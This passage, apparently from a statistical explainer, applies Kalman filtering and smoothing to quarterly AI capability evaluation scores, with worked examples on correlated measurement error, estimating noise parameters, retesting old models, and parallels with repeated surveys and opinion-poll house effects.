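Later scores affect the estimate for a quarter only through capability in the next quarter. If the analyst knew θ_(k+1) exactly, scores after quarter k would add no information about θ_k. The backward pass uses this property to work from the last quarter to the first.

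Given the scores up to quarter k, θ_k has variance P_k and θ_(k+1) has variance P⁻_(k+1). Their covariance is P_k, because θ_(k+1) is θ_k plus independent growth. If θ_(k+1) turns out one unit higher than predicted, the best estimate of θ_k therefore rises by

G_k = P_k / P⁻_(k+1)

The analyst never learns θ_(k+1) exactly, but its smoothed estimate takes its place. With s marking smoothed values, the equations are

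mˢ_k = m_k + G_k (mˢ_(k+1) − m⁻_(k+1))

Pˢ_k = P_k + G_k² (Pˢ_(k+1) − P⁻_(k+1))

The last quarter has no later scores, so its smoothed estimate equals its filtered one, 1.19. That is 0.15 above the prediction of 1.04. For the third quarter, G is 0.071/0.111 = 0.64, so the estimate rises by 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.09, from 0.74 to 0.83. This is still 0.10 below the third quarter's prediction of 0.93, so the second-quarter estimate falls by 0.07.

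| Quarter | Score | Filtered estimate | G | Smoothed estimate | Standard deviation, filtered | Standard deviation, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.19 | | 1.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The smoothed estimates rise every quarter, so the apparent fall has disappeared. After an adjustment for expected growth, the smoothed estimate for the third quarter is a weighted average of all four scores. The weights, in order, are 18%, 23%, 33% and 26%, so the third quarter's own score gets only a third of the weight.

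The same four values also minimise the sum

Σ (y_k − θ_k)² / r + Σ (θ_k − θ_(k−1) − μ)² / q

The first term penalises distance from the scores and the second penalises growth that differs from μ. In a model with normal errors, the most probable path and the smoothed estimates are the same, as Särkkä and Svensson note.

### The chance that capability fell

Capability might have fallen between the second and third quarters even though the smoothed estimates rose by 0.27. To find the probability, the analyst needs the variance of the change. Adding the two smoothed variances gives a standard deviation of 0.32 and a 20% chance of a fall, but this is wrong because neighbouring estimates share most of their data. Their errors have covariance G_k Pˢ_(k+1), which here means a correlation of 0.69. The variance of the change is

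Pˢ_2 + Pˢ_3 − 2 G_2 Pˢ_3 = 0.053 + 0.053 − 0.073 = 0.033

The standard deviation is 0.18, and the chance of a fall is about 7%. Software that reports only a separate error band for each date leaves out the covariance between dates, so a reader cannot reliably judge a change from the bands alone.

This 7% is conditional on the values of μ, q and r, and it would be far too low if the developer had shipped a faulty update in the third quarter.

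### Precision in a long series

As a series gets longer, the variance of the filtered estimate settles at a constant value, where the information from each new score just makes up for the uncertainty added since the last one. Setting P_k equal to P_(k−1) in the filter equations gives a quadratic equation for the variance of the prediction, with the solution

P⁻ = [q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2

With q = 0.04 and r = 0.16, P⁻ is 0.102 and the gain K is 0.39. The filtered variance is K × r = 0.062, so the standard deviation is 0.25.

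In the middle of a long series, the analyst could also run the filter backwards from the far end, to get a prediction for the same date from the later scores alone. Its variance is P⁻ too, by symmetry. Adding the precisions of the filtered estimate and this backward prediction gives the smoothed variance, which simplifies to

Pˢ = r / √(1 + 4r/q)

In the example, the smoothed estimate has a variance of 0.039 and so a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the filtered estimate and 0.40 for a single score. The filtered estimate is as precise as an average of 2.6 independent scores of a system that doesn't change, and the smoothed estimate is as precise as an average of 4.1.

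Most of this benefit comes quickly. The filtered estimate already had a standard deviation of 0.26 after four scores, and a hundred more would hardly improve it, because the system has changed since the old scores were measured. In the long run, a score that arrives four quarters later moves a smoothed estimate by only about 5% of the gap between that score and its predicted value. Some programs therefore use fixed-lag smoothing, which revises each estimate for a set number of dates and then stops. *Automatic numerical differentiation by maximum likelihood estimation of state-space model* (2016) uses fixed-lag smoothing to estimate rates of change from noisy data.

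Testing more often helps. With monthly tests of the same precision, q falls to 0.013 per interval, and the long-run standard deviations are 0.20 for the filtered estimate and 0.15 for the smoothed one. If capability were constant, three times as many tests would reduce the smoothed figure to 0.11.

### When q/r is very small or very large

The ratio of q to r determines the gain. With r held at 0.16, the long-run values are:

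| q/r | Gain K | Standard deviation, filtered | Standard deviation, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the largest ratio, smoothing neither helps nor does much harm.

When q = 0, growth is exactly μ in every quarter, so the smoothed estimates in the four-score example lie on a straight line, at 0.25, 0.55, 0.85 and 1.15. The gain for the kth score is 1/k, so the filter averages all the scores after adjusting for growth. The standard deviation continues to fall as 0.40/√k.

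Smoothing can be most misleading in this setting. Suppose capability jumps by one logit beyond the expected growth just before the twentieth test. With q = 0, the filter would add only 5% of the jump to its estimate after that test, and would report a standard deviation of 0.09. With q = 0.04, the estimate would include 39% of the jump after one score, 63% after two and 77% after three.

In the four-score example, with μ and r unchanged, the smoothed estimates drop from the second quarter to the third only if q is above 0.48, three times r. This means the unpredictable growth would need a standard deviation of at least 0.69 logits a quarter. An evaluator who finds that implausible should attribute the drop in the scores to error, but one who knows that the developer replaces the system's weights every month might not.

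### Missing tests, irregular dates and several tests on one date

If a quarter has no score, the filter skips the update and keeps the prediction. Without the third evaluation, for example, the filtered estimate for that quarter would be 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Smoothing with the fourth score would then raise the estimate to 1.00 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.28. With the actual third score of 0.5, the smoothed estimate was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

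The estimate filled in for a missing evaluation is reliable only if the reason it is missing is unrelated to its result. If a developer leaves out disappointing evaluations, the filter will fill each gap with the expected growth.

When dates are irregular, the prediction step uses μΔ and qΔ for a gap of length Δ. Once the filter in the example has reached a steady state, the gain is 0.30 for a score two weeks after the previous one and 0.58 for a score a year after the previous one. The analyst can also add dates without tests, and the two passes will produce estimates for them.

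Expected growth and uncertainty need not accumulate over the same period. Wang and colleagues counted at most 14 days of expected growth between two tests, since pupils on holiday may not be improving, but let the process variance increase over the whole gap. Some of their pupils went more than 100 days without a test. An analyst could do the same for a deployed system if its developer has paused updates but the log of updates may be incomplete.

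When several tests fall on one date and their errors are independent, the filter predicts once and then updates once for each test. Equivalently, the analyst can average the scores, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance), and update once with the result. The precision of this average is the sum of the individual precisions. Scores with variances of 0.16 and 0.04 have precisions of 6.25 and 25, so their weighted average has a precision of 31.25 and a variance of 0.032. If the tests share a session effect, adding the precisions overstates the precision of the average.

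The following pseudocode covers all of these cases. For each date k, gap(k) is the time since the previous date, and r(k) is the variance of the combined score.

```
m(1) = y(1);  P(1) = r(1)

for k = 2 to n:                          # forward pass
    mp(k) = m(k-1) + mu * gap(k)
    Pp(k) = P(k-1) + q * gap(k)
    if date k has a score:
        K    = Pp(k) / (Pp(k) + r(k))
        m(k) = mp(k) + K * (y(k) - mp(k))
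        P(k) = (1 - K) * Pp(k)
    else:
        m(k) = mp(k);  P(k) = Pp(k)

ms(n) = m(n);  Ps(n) = P(n)

for k = n-1 down to 1:                   # backward pass
    G     = P(k) / Pp(k+1)
    ms(k) = m(k) + G * (ms(k+1) - mp(k+1))
    Ps(k) = P(k) + G^2 * (Ps(k+1) - Pp(k+1))
```

### Estimating q and r by maximum likelihood

So far we have taken q and r as given, but an analyst can estimate them from the scores. After the adjustment for expected growth, the squared difference between two scores a time Δ apart averages qΔ + 2r. Only the qΔ term, which comes from unpredictable growth, increases with the time between scores, so the analyst can separate it from the 2r that comes from measurement error.

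Maximum likelihood chooses the values under which the observed scores would have been most probable. The forward pass supplies what the calculation needs. Let v_k be the gap between score k and its prediction, and let S_k = P⁻_k + r be its variance. Then

log-likelihood = −½ Σ [ln(2πS_k) + v_k² / S_k]

The first term inside the brackets penalises large variances, and the second penalises gaps that are large relative to their variance. Without the first term, a large enough variance would explain any gap. A program runs the filter for many values of q and r and keeps the pair with the highest total. It can also vary μ in the same search. *Automatic numerical differentiation* uses maximum likelihood to estimate the starting state and both variances.

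An alternative is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between smoothing with the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from the smoothed values. Ghahramani and Roweis extended this method to non-linear models by using an approximate smoother in the first step. Re-estimating q has to include the uncertainty in the smoothed values, because these values vary too little around the expected growth after smoothing has removed some of the real variation along with the noise.

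### Why short series often put q at zero

With μ held at 0.30 and r at 0.16, the likelihood for the four scores is highest at q = 0. One round of expectation-maximisation lowers q from 0.040 to 0.036, and further rounds slowly reduce it towards zero.

The scores alternate between high and low, as independent errors do. A random walk would tend to stay high or low once it had moved. The scores alternate more than we would expect from r alone, and the best-fitting q would be negative if a variance could be negative, so the search stops at zero.

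The estimate of q is often zero in short series even when capability varies. If the true values are q = 0.04 and r = 0.16, and the analyst knows μ and r, the estimate of q is zero for about 55% of series with four scores and about 20% of series with sixteen. It is zero more often if the analyst also estimates μ, because the fitted slope accounts for some of the slow movement that would otherwise raise the estimate of q.

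An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that growth is steady, and maximum likelihood tends to choose the heaviest smoothing when the evidence for it is weakest. In the four-score example, the data are only 1.2 times as probable under q = 0 as under q = 0.04, and about three times as probable as under q = 0.48, the value at which the smoothed estimates still show the third-quarter fall. Yet an analyst who plugged in q = 0 would report a standard deviation of 0.20 for every quarter and a zero chance that capability fell.

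Measuring r separately, through an error inventory, is useful because it leaves one fewer unknown to estimate. Pooling several series can help estimate q. Wang and colleagues estimated a single process variance for all their pupils because a separate value for each pupil would have been hard to distinguish from that pupil's day-to-day error. They did not think they could estimate this variance effectively while a series was still coming in, so for real-time estimates they fixed it at the value from the full record.

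Even a lot of data can leave q uncertain. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, ten pupils each answered 40 questions on 50 days. The true standard deviation of one day's unpredictable growth was 0.022 logits, and the 95% interval ran from 0.015 to 0.048. For q, the upper end of the interval is more than ten times the lower end.

### Using a prior for q

A Bayesian analysis averages the results over many values of q instead of using just one. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before the data are taken into account. The average is then weighted by how plausible each value is given the data.

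The choice of prior matters when q is near zero. A common default for a scale parameter gives the standard deviation √q a density proportional to 1/√q, which puts unlimited weight on values close to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this default would not produce a valid probability distribution in their model, and instead used a prior that in effect treats all values of √q as equally plausible. With μ and r fixed, applying a prior of this kind to the four scores leaves roughly a 30% chance that q is above 0.48, so these scores cannot rule out that the fall was real.

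Evaluators often know enough to choose a more informative prior. If earlier versions of a system rarely moved by more than half a logit in a quarter beyond the trend, the prior on √q can put most of its weight below 0.25. The result then depends explicitly on that judgement, and others can rerun the smoother with a different prior.

### Why pass/fail results need a different filter

The linear filter assumes normal errors with a known variance. With pass/fail results, the variance depends on the true success rate, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The normal approximation is good for success rates near 50% on a hundred tasks, but near 0% or 100% the errors are skewed, and the filter cannot use a perfect score.

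Särkkä and Svensson explain that a curved link between the unobserved quantity and the measurement, such as the logistic curve, makes the state-space model non-linear, so it needs a non-linear filter. If the growth model is a random walk, only the update step of the forward pass changes. The backward pass does not use the measurement model, so the same backward pass can be run on approximate filtered estimates.

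The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it at the predicted capability. Let p̂ be the success rate at the prediction m⁻, and suppose the system solves x of n tasks. The update is

P = 1 / [1/P⁻ + n p̂(1 − p̂)]

m = m⁻ + P (x − n p̂)

The formula compares the number of solved tasks with the number expected, so it can handle a perfect score. It works well if the predicted capability, m⁻, is close to the system's actual capability. Otherwise, the slope and variance of the curve may be very different at the two points.

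The Laplace approximation instead finds the most probable value of θ given both the prediction and the count, and fits a normal distribution around that peak. A sharper peak gives a smaller variance. A program can find the peak by repeating the extended update, each time drawing the straight line at the latest estimate, until the estimate stops changing. For a whole series, the program searches in the same way for the most probable path through all the dates, and each round of the search is one run of a Kalman smoother. Wang and colleagues cite 1992 work by Fahrmeir that uses extended Kalman filtering to find such peaks.

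Consider a system that solves all 100 tasks when the prediction was 3.0 logits, or 95%. If the prediction has a variance of 0.10, the extended filter gives 3.33 and the Laplace approximation 3.34. If little is known about the system and the prediction has a variance of 1, the methods differ:

| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Extended filter | 3.86 | 0.43 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.32 | 0.66 |
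| Exact calculation | 4.43 | 0.66 |

The extended filter's estimate is too low and its error band too narrow, because it assumes that the test is as informative at higher capabilities as at a success rate of 95%. The Laplace estimate is slightly below the exact average because a perfect score sets no upper limit on capability, which gives the exact distribution a longer upper tail.

### Simulation by forward filtering and backward sampling

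Simulation can avoid the normal approximation altogether. Wang and colleagues give every pass/fail answer a hidden continuous score, which is positive if the pupil answered correctly and negative otherwise. The noise in this hidden score follows a logistic distribution, which is equivalent to a normal distribution whose variance is itself random. Once the program has drawn values for the hidden scores and their variances, the model is linear with normal errors, and the ordinary filter is exact. The program then repeats these steps:

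1. Draw the hidden scores and their variances, given the current abilities and the observed answers.
2. Run the Kalman filter forward through the hidden scores.
3. Draw the last ability from its filtered distribution, then work backwards, drawing each ability given the one just drawn for the following date.
4. Draw the growth rates, the process variance and the other parameters, given the abilities.

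The third step draws the whole path of abilities at once. Drawing one date at a time would be slow, because neighbouring abilities are so closely related that each draw could change an ability only slightly. Wang and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds and judged informally, from plots of the draws, that the values had settled after at most 30,000. For each date, the median of the later draws is the estimate, and the middle 95% is its interval.

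Each draw is a complete possible history, so the analyst can count the draws in which capability declines between any two dates instead of working out the covariance. The draws also use different values of q, so the intervals include uncertainty about how much to smooth.

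## What correlated noise does to the estimate, and how to model it

The filter in the worked example treated errors at different dates as independent. Real scores often share errors, and the effect on the estimate depends on how long a shared error lasts. The error may end with the session, stay constant for as long as the evaluator uses the same tasks, or fade over several quarters.

### Errors shared within a session

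Suppose an evaluator runs four passes through a test each quarter, all in one session. Each pass has its own error, with a variance of 0.16 in squared logits, and all four share a session effect with a variance of 0.12. Averaging reduces only the passes' own errors:

r = 0.12 + 0.16/4 = 0.16

This matches the r in the worked example, where q was 0.04. An analyst who considered only the agreement among the four passes would use r = 0.16/4 = 0.04. The gain would rise from 0.39 to 0.62, and the estimate would follow each good or bad session too closely. In the long run, the filter would report a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate's error) of 0.16, but the actual standard error would be 0.28. Its 95% intervals would contain the true capability only about 73% of the time. With the correct r, the reported and actual standard errors are both 0.25.

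Entering the passes as separate scores would also overstate their precision, because a filter that treats them as independent would give their average a variance of 0.28/4 = 0.07. The analyst should either combine each session into one score with r = 0.16 or put the session effect into the measurement model, as Wang and colleagues do for tests a pupil takes on the same day.

Splitting the same four passes between two sessions gives r = 0.12/2 + 0.16/4 = 0.10, which lowers the filtered standard error to 0.22 without any extra runs. Comparisons between two models, by contrast, are more precise when both run in the same session. If the session affects them equally, its effect cancels out of the difference between their scores, which then has a variance of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, compared with 0.32 for separate sessions. A filter that tracks both models jointly needs to include a covariance of 0.12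 between their errors from the same session.

### A constant error from one set of tasks

An evaluator who reuses one set of tasks repeats the same luck of the draw in every score. Suppose capability rises in a straight line over eight quarters:

y_t = a + b(t − 4.5) + c + e_t, for t = 1 to 8

Here a is average capability over the period, b is growth per quarter, c is the constant error from the tasks, and e_t is a fresh error each quarter. Each score has an error variance of 0.16, with 0.1225 from c and 0.0375 from e_t.

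The average of the eight scores contains c in full, so its variance is 0.1225 + 0.0375/8 = 0.127 and its standard error is 0.36. The estimated slope is

slope = Σ(t − 4.5)y_t / Σ(t − 4.5)²

The distances from the midpoint, t − 4.5, add up to zero, so a constant error has no effect on the slope. The squared distances add up to 42, so the slope has a variance of 0.0375/42 and a standard error of 0.030.

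If the analyst assumed that all eight errors were independent, the standard errors would be √(0.16/8) = 0.14 for the average level and √(0.16/42) = 0.062 for the slope. The first is far too small and the second is twice as large as it should be. A rise of 0.10 logits a quarter would then be only 1.6 standard errors, when it is actually 3.3, which is strong evidence of growth.

Analysts often estimate the error from the scatter of the scores around the fitted line. That scatter reflects only e_t, so they would get the right standard error for the slope but a standard error of 0.07 for the level, about a fifth of the true value. Adding more quarters on the same tasks would shrink this estimate further, while the true standard error would stay at about 0.35. If capability grows by 0.30 logits a quarter, a constant error of 0.35 also moves the forecast date for crossing a threshold by more than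 one quarter.

Kwa and colleagues at METR have more confidence in the slope of the time-horizon trend than in any one model's horizon, because the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. Tasks that take a human the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample with many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon.

Kwa and colleagues also found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. If an evaluator compared two models' average success rates on a random sample of tasks, their sampling errors would have the same correlation, and the standard error of the difference would be about half what independent errors would give. The correlation between errors in time horizons is probably lower, because task length is one reason models succeed on the same tasks and METR's fitted curve already takes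 it into account. An analyst can preserve this correlation in a bootstrap by drawing one set of tasks for each resample and refitting every model to it. Separate draws for each model would make the trend look less certain than it is.

### When the error does not cancel

The error from the choice of tasks cancels out of the slope only if it is the same at every date. Suppose the evaluator replaces all the tasks after four quarters, and the errors of the old and new sets are independent. Part of the difference between those errors then enters the slope of a straight line fitted to all eight scores, and the slope's standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.099. The estimated level becomes more certain because it averages over two independent sets of tasks.

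| Tasks | Standard error of average level | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Same set for eight quarters | 0.36 | 0.030 |
| New set after four quarters | 0.26 | 0.099 |
| New set after four quarters, with the first four systems retested on it | 0.26 | 0.028 |
| Fresh set every quarter | 0.14 | 0.062 |

Changing the task set once, with no systems tested on both sets, hurts the slope estimate more than using new tasks every quarter, because all the scores on one side of the change shift together. Adding a term for a step at the changeover lowers the standard error of the slope to 0.061, but the growth estimate then uses only changes within each half. Retesting the earlier systems on the new tasks works much better, because all eight quarters then have scores on the same tasks.

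The cancellation also fails if the tasks favour some models more than others. If the error grew steadily from zero to 0.35 logits over the eight quarters, it would add 0.05 logits a quarter to the slope, which is more than the slope's standard error. This could happen if old tasks leaked into the training data of newer models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the correlation between models' errors may change over a series.

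Prompts can have the same uneven effect. Li and Ni test all models on the same prompts, which removes a prompt's effect from comparisons if it is equal for all the models. The reversals they found when they added solved examples show that the effect sometimes differs between models. Most of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. On the school science questions, its score dropped with two examples, but not when they presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat. Changing the format between quarters would therefore have shifted one model's series and left others almost unchanged.

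Errors in the human task times have a similar limit. A METR note argues that such errors would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, even if they were related to task length, because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Overstating the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two would add one doubling to those 13. But most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, and only recent models can solve many of them. With a doubling time of four months, the same error could account for one of the last year's three doublings. The note therefore warns that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

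### Errors that fade over several dates

Suppose an evaluator replaces a randomly chosen fifth of the tasks each quarter. After one quarter 80% of the original tasks remain, after two quarters 64%, and after three about half. The error from the choice of tasks fades at the same rate. If v_t is the error in quarter t's score, then

v_t = φv_{t−1} + e_t

where φ is the fraction that carries over and e_t is new, independent error. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). At φ = 0, each quarter's error is independent, like that of a quarter with its own session. At φ = 1 with no new error, v_t is constant.

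Take q = 0.04, a total error variance r of 0.16 and φ = 0.8. The ordinary filter sees the right r but assumes that φ is zero. It settles at a gain of 0.39 and reports a standard error of 0.25. To find the actual figure, let ε_t be the estimate minus the true capability. Substituting the score into the filter's update gives

ε_t = (1 − K)(ε_{t−1} − w_t) + Kv_t

The previous estimate absorbed part of v_{t−1}, and 80% of v_{t−1} is still present in the new score. This makes v_t correlated with ε_{t−1}, which it would not be if the errors in the scores were independent. The filter treats the repeated error as new evidence and moves the estimate further in the same wrong direction.

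Let C be the long-run covariance between ε_t and v_t. Multiplying the equation by v_t and averaging gives

C = (1 − K)φC + Kr, so C = Kr / [1 − (1 − K)φ] = 0.122

The long-run variance V of the estimate's error satisfies

V = (1 − K)²(V + q) + K²r + 2K(1 − K)φC

When the errors are independent, the last term is zero and V is 0.062, the variance the filter reports. With φ = 0.8, V is 0.136 and the true standard error is 0.37. The reported 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 logits on either side of the estimate. That is only 1.33 true standard errors, so the interval covers the true capability about 82% of the time.

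Smoothing makes the overconfidence worse:

| Estimate | Standard error reported by the ordinary method | Its actual standard error | Coverage of its 95% interval | Standard error with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.25 | 0.37 | 82% | 0.35 |
| Smoothed | 0.20 | 0.34 | 75% | 0.31 |

A single score has a standard error of 0.40, and even the correct smoother removes less than a quarter of it because neighbouring scores contain much of the same error.

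### Adding the error to the state

The figures in the last column come from a filter that estimates the error along with capability. The quantities that a filter tracks from date to date make up its state, and the enlarged state has two components:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + μ + w_t

v_t = φv_{t−1} + e_t

y_t = θ_t + v_t

Bryson and Henrikson (1967), in *Estimation Using Sampled-Data Containing Sequentially Correlated Noise*, attribute this method to Kalman and call it the augmented state approach. It was already the usual method when Fraser (1967) wrote *Correcting Fixed Dimension Kalman Gain Vectors to Account for Colored Measurement Noise* for the Apollo programme, and *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025), a radar tracking paper, still calls it standard. Engineers treat constant errors the same way. Zanetti and Bishop (2017), in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases*,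 describe adding a sensor's unknown bias to the state and estimating it.

In the example, a score is exactly capability plus v_t, so any error in the estimate of capability has an equal and opposite error in the estimate of v_t. Let P be the variance of the filtered estimate and σ²_e the variance of the new error, which is 0.16 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.0576. The gap between the next score and its prediction has variance

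S = (1 − φ)²P + q + σ²_e

and its covariance with next quarter's capability is (1 − φ)P + q. After the next score, the variance becomes

P_new = P + q − [(1 − φ)P + q]² / S

In the long run, P_new equals P. Substituting the numbers gives P² + 0.36P − 0.0576 = 0, so P = 0.12. The standard error is √0.12, or about 0.35.

The correct filter therefore reduces the actual error only from 0.37 to 0.35. The reported error changes more, rising from 0.25 to 0.35, and now matches the actual error. In this example, an analyst could keep the ordinary filter and widen its intervals, losing little accuracy. In the memo, Fraser looks for a compromise that adjusts the gain without enlarging the state, and acknowledges that this cannot match the full method. It would barely help here, because the best constant gain is about 0.40 and the ordinary filter already uses 0.39.

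The two filters react differently to a jump. Suppose scores rise by one logit more than expected and stay there. The ordinary filter adds 39% of the rise to its estimate after one quarter and 86% after four. The correct filter adds 63% at once but reaches only 75% after four quarters. It responds strongly at first because the error changes slowly, so a large sudden rise is unlikely to be all error. Further high scores are weak evidence about the cause of the rise, since a persistent error would also keep scores high, and the filter therefore adds little more.

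Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise*, found the same overconfidence in a simulation with a smoothly varying error. The ordinary filter followed the observations too closely, and its error band seemed too small. A filter that took the correlations into account converged more steadily on the true value. Its estimates improved markedly with a window of only two observations, and a window of five worked almost as well as the whole history. They propose the method for robots, whose camera-based estimates of position can be wrong in the same direction for many steps.

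Bryson and Henrikson warn of a numerical problem with the augmented state. The measurement equation no longer has an error term, so the filter treats some combinations of the state as known exactly, and rounding errors can grow when little changes between measurements. Their alternative subtracts the part of the old error that carries over:

y_t − φy_{t−1} = (1 − φ)θ_{t−1} + μ + w_t + e_t

Differencing removes the fading error, so the filter has to track only capability. It needs a special start because the first difference requires two scores. Kurtz and Lin cite a 2014 proof that differencing and the augmented state are equivalent in theory. For a short evaluation series with only two components, the augmented version is easier to set up. Adding independent run-to-run variation as a separate error term also avoids the numerical problem.

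### Why one series cannot separate persistent noise from growth

The calculations above took φ as given. Estimating it from the scores is difficult because persistent errors look like real changes in capability. The abstract of the thesis *Time Series Methods and Repeated Sample Surveys* describes the same ambiguity in surveys, where a pattern over time can come from interviewing the same people again or from the quantity that the survey measures.

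In the extreme case, the error is also a random walk. The scores are then the sum of two random walks, and an analyst can estimate from them only the sum of the two process variances. The scores are equally probable however the analyst divides the unpredictable movement between capability and error, even if all of it goes to one.

When φ is 0.8, the two explanations differ only slightly. After subtracting expected growth, the change between neighbouring scores has variance q + 2r(1 − φ) = 0.104, and neighbouring changes have covariance −r(1 − φ)² = −0.0064, so their correlation is −0.06. If the scores had no error and capability followed a random walk, the correlation would be zero. Eight quarterly scores give seven changes, enough to estimate the correlation to within about ±0.4. Distinguishing −0.06 from zero would take hundreds of quarters.

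An analyst who estimates q and r from the scores can therefore do worse than one who takes them from the error inventory. In the ordinary model, only q = 0.091 and r = 0.006 reproduce the variance and correlation of these changes. With those values, the filter would treat the scores as almost free of noise and report a standard error of 0.08. The actual standard error would be 0.40, the same as for an unsmoothed score, and 95% intervals would cover the true capability about 30% of the time. A longer series would not help, because it would only make the parameter estimates for the wrong model more precise.

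An analyst cannot estimate a constant error c from the scores alone, however long the series, because adding c to every score has the same effect as adding c to capability at every date. If the filter starts with no information about capability and a variance of 0.1225 for c, the variance of c will still be 0.1225 after a hundred quarters. To estimate c, the analyst needs data in which capability and error do not move together.

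### Retesting old models

If the score of a model with fixed weights changes by more than the variation between runs can explain, something in the evaluation has changed. The evaluator can store a few old models and retest them alongside each new one. If the error follows the AR(1) pattern, the squared difference between two scores of a stored model taken k quarters apart averages 2r(1 − φ^k), plus a term for the variation between runs. Measuring this average for several values of k gives estimates of r and φ without any assumption about growth.

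Retesting an old model can also correct the new model's score. In the first example, the session effect had a variance of 0.12 and the average of four passes had an independent error variance of 0.04. Suppose the evaluator also runs four passes of an old model whose long-run average is well known. The old model's deviation from that average measures the session effect with an error variance of 0.04. Combined with the original variance of 0.12, this reduces the variance of the session effect to 1/(1/0.12 + 1/0.04) = 0.03. The new model's measurement variance then falls from 0.16 to 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, and its filtered standard error falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

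Spending the four extra passes on a second session for the new model would be almost as good, with an r of 0.12/2 + 0.16/8 = 0.08, but running the old model also shows how large the session effects are and how long they last. The correction assumes that a session affects both models equally, which is doubtful if, for example, time-outs affect only the model that works longer on each task. Running several old models of different kinds would test this assumption.

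Old models have to remain available. Kwa and colleagues could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered them, so they used the closest available substitutes and kept the original release dates. Open-weight models are safer references because the evaluator can keep a copy.

### Fresh tasks and overlapping versions

Detecting a task set's constant error requires parallel tasks, which are new tasks written to the same specification. Retesting an old model on the original tasks doesn't work because the error affects its old and new scores equally. When a system takes both sets in one session, the difference between its scores reflects only the errors of the two sets and the variation between runs, with no growth or session effect. One pair of sets gives a poor estimate of the variance of c, but several sets improve both that estimate and the estimate of the level.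 Averaging over four independent sets reduces the constant error from 0.35 to 0.35/√4, or about 0.18.

The table of task changes shows that keeping tasks helps to measure growth, while replacing them helps to measure the level. Official statisticians face the same trade-off in labour force surveys and usually replace part of the sample at a time. Pfeffermann's *Time series modeling of repeated survey data* reviews how the methods for such surveys developed. Classical sampling theory treated each month's true figure as a constant unrelated to the other months' figures. In the 1970s, Alastair Scott and Fred Smith began to treat the true figures as a time series that changes gradually, and modelled the sampling errors separately. They observed that without a model for the true figures, earlier surveys with entirely different samples cannot improve the current estimate, which wastes information.

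When samples overlap, their errors are correlated, and the pattern depends largely on the rotation scheme. If the evaluator replaces a random fifth of the tasks each quarter, the correlation shrinks by 20% a quarter. If the evaluator always replaces the oldest fifth, it falls linearly, from 0.8 after one quarter to zero after five. For correlations that end after a fixed time, Scott, Smith and a colleague used a moving-average model, in which an error affects only a set number of later dates. *Modelling and estimation for repeated surveys* (Binder and Dick, 1989) combines autoregressive and moving-average terms for both the true figures and the errors. An evaluator who controls the rotation can calculate much of the correlation in advance, without estimating φ from a few noisy scores.

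*Estimation and Seasonal Adjustment of Population Means Using Data from Repeated Surveys* (Pfeffermann, 1991) uses the separate results of each panel, the group of people who joined the survey at the same time. The Israeli labour force survey interviewed each panel for two quarters, dropped it for two, and interviewed it again for two more, so half the sample was the same from one quarter to the next. Because the panels in a given quarter measured the same population, differences between them could not come from changes in unemployment, and they revealed error that the overall average would have hidden.

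The panels also differed systematically, because people answer differently as they tire of the interviews or as the survey moves from face-to-face to telephone. Pfeffermann gives each panel position its own bias. Brakel and Krieg do something similar for the Dutch survey, which interviews each panel five times, three months apart. They assume that first interviews are unbiased, let the biases of later interviews drift, and add a step when the survey's design changes. Statistics Netherlands has used the model for its official monthly figures since 2010.

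An AI evaluator could group tasks by how long they have been in use. If leaks into training data are a problem, new models should do better on old tasks than on new ones of the same kind, while models that predate the old tasks should not. The counterpart of the Dutch assumption would then be that unpublished tasks are unbiased. This is plausible for leaks, but it doesn't establish whether the tasks resemble real work.

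Tracking many separate errors makes the state large. Pfeffermann and Richard Tiller developed a filter that uses the correlations between errors without adding the errors to the state. The filter loses some information from older scores, but very little in their simulations. A single evaluation series is short enough that the full calculation is easy to run.

### House effects in opinion polls

Polling firms differ in how they find and question voters, which gives each firm a lasting bias known as a house effect. AI evaluators differ in their agent software, prompts and scoring rules in much the same way. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, combined 66 polls by five firms before Australia's 2004 election. In his model, support for the governing Coalition follows a daily random walk, and a poll by firm j on day t has the expected value

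support on day t + house effect of firm j

Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls' results. Polls by different firms at about the same time show how their house effects differ, but not which firm is right. Adding two points to every house effect and subtracting two points from support on every day would leave every predicted poll result unchanged. Jackman therefore fixed support on election day at the actual result, 52.74%.

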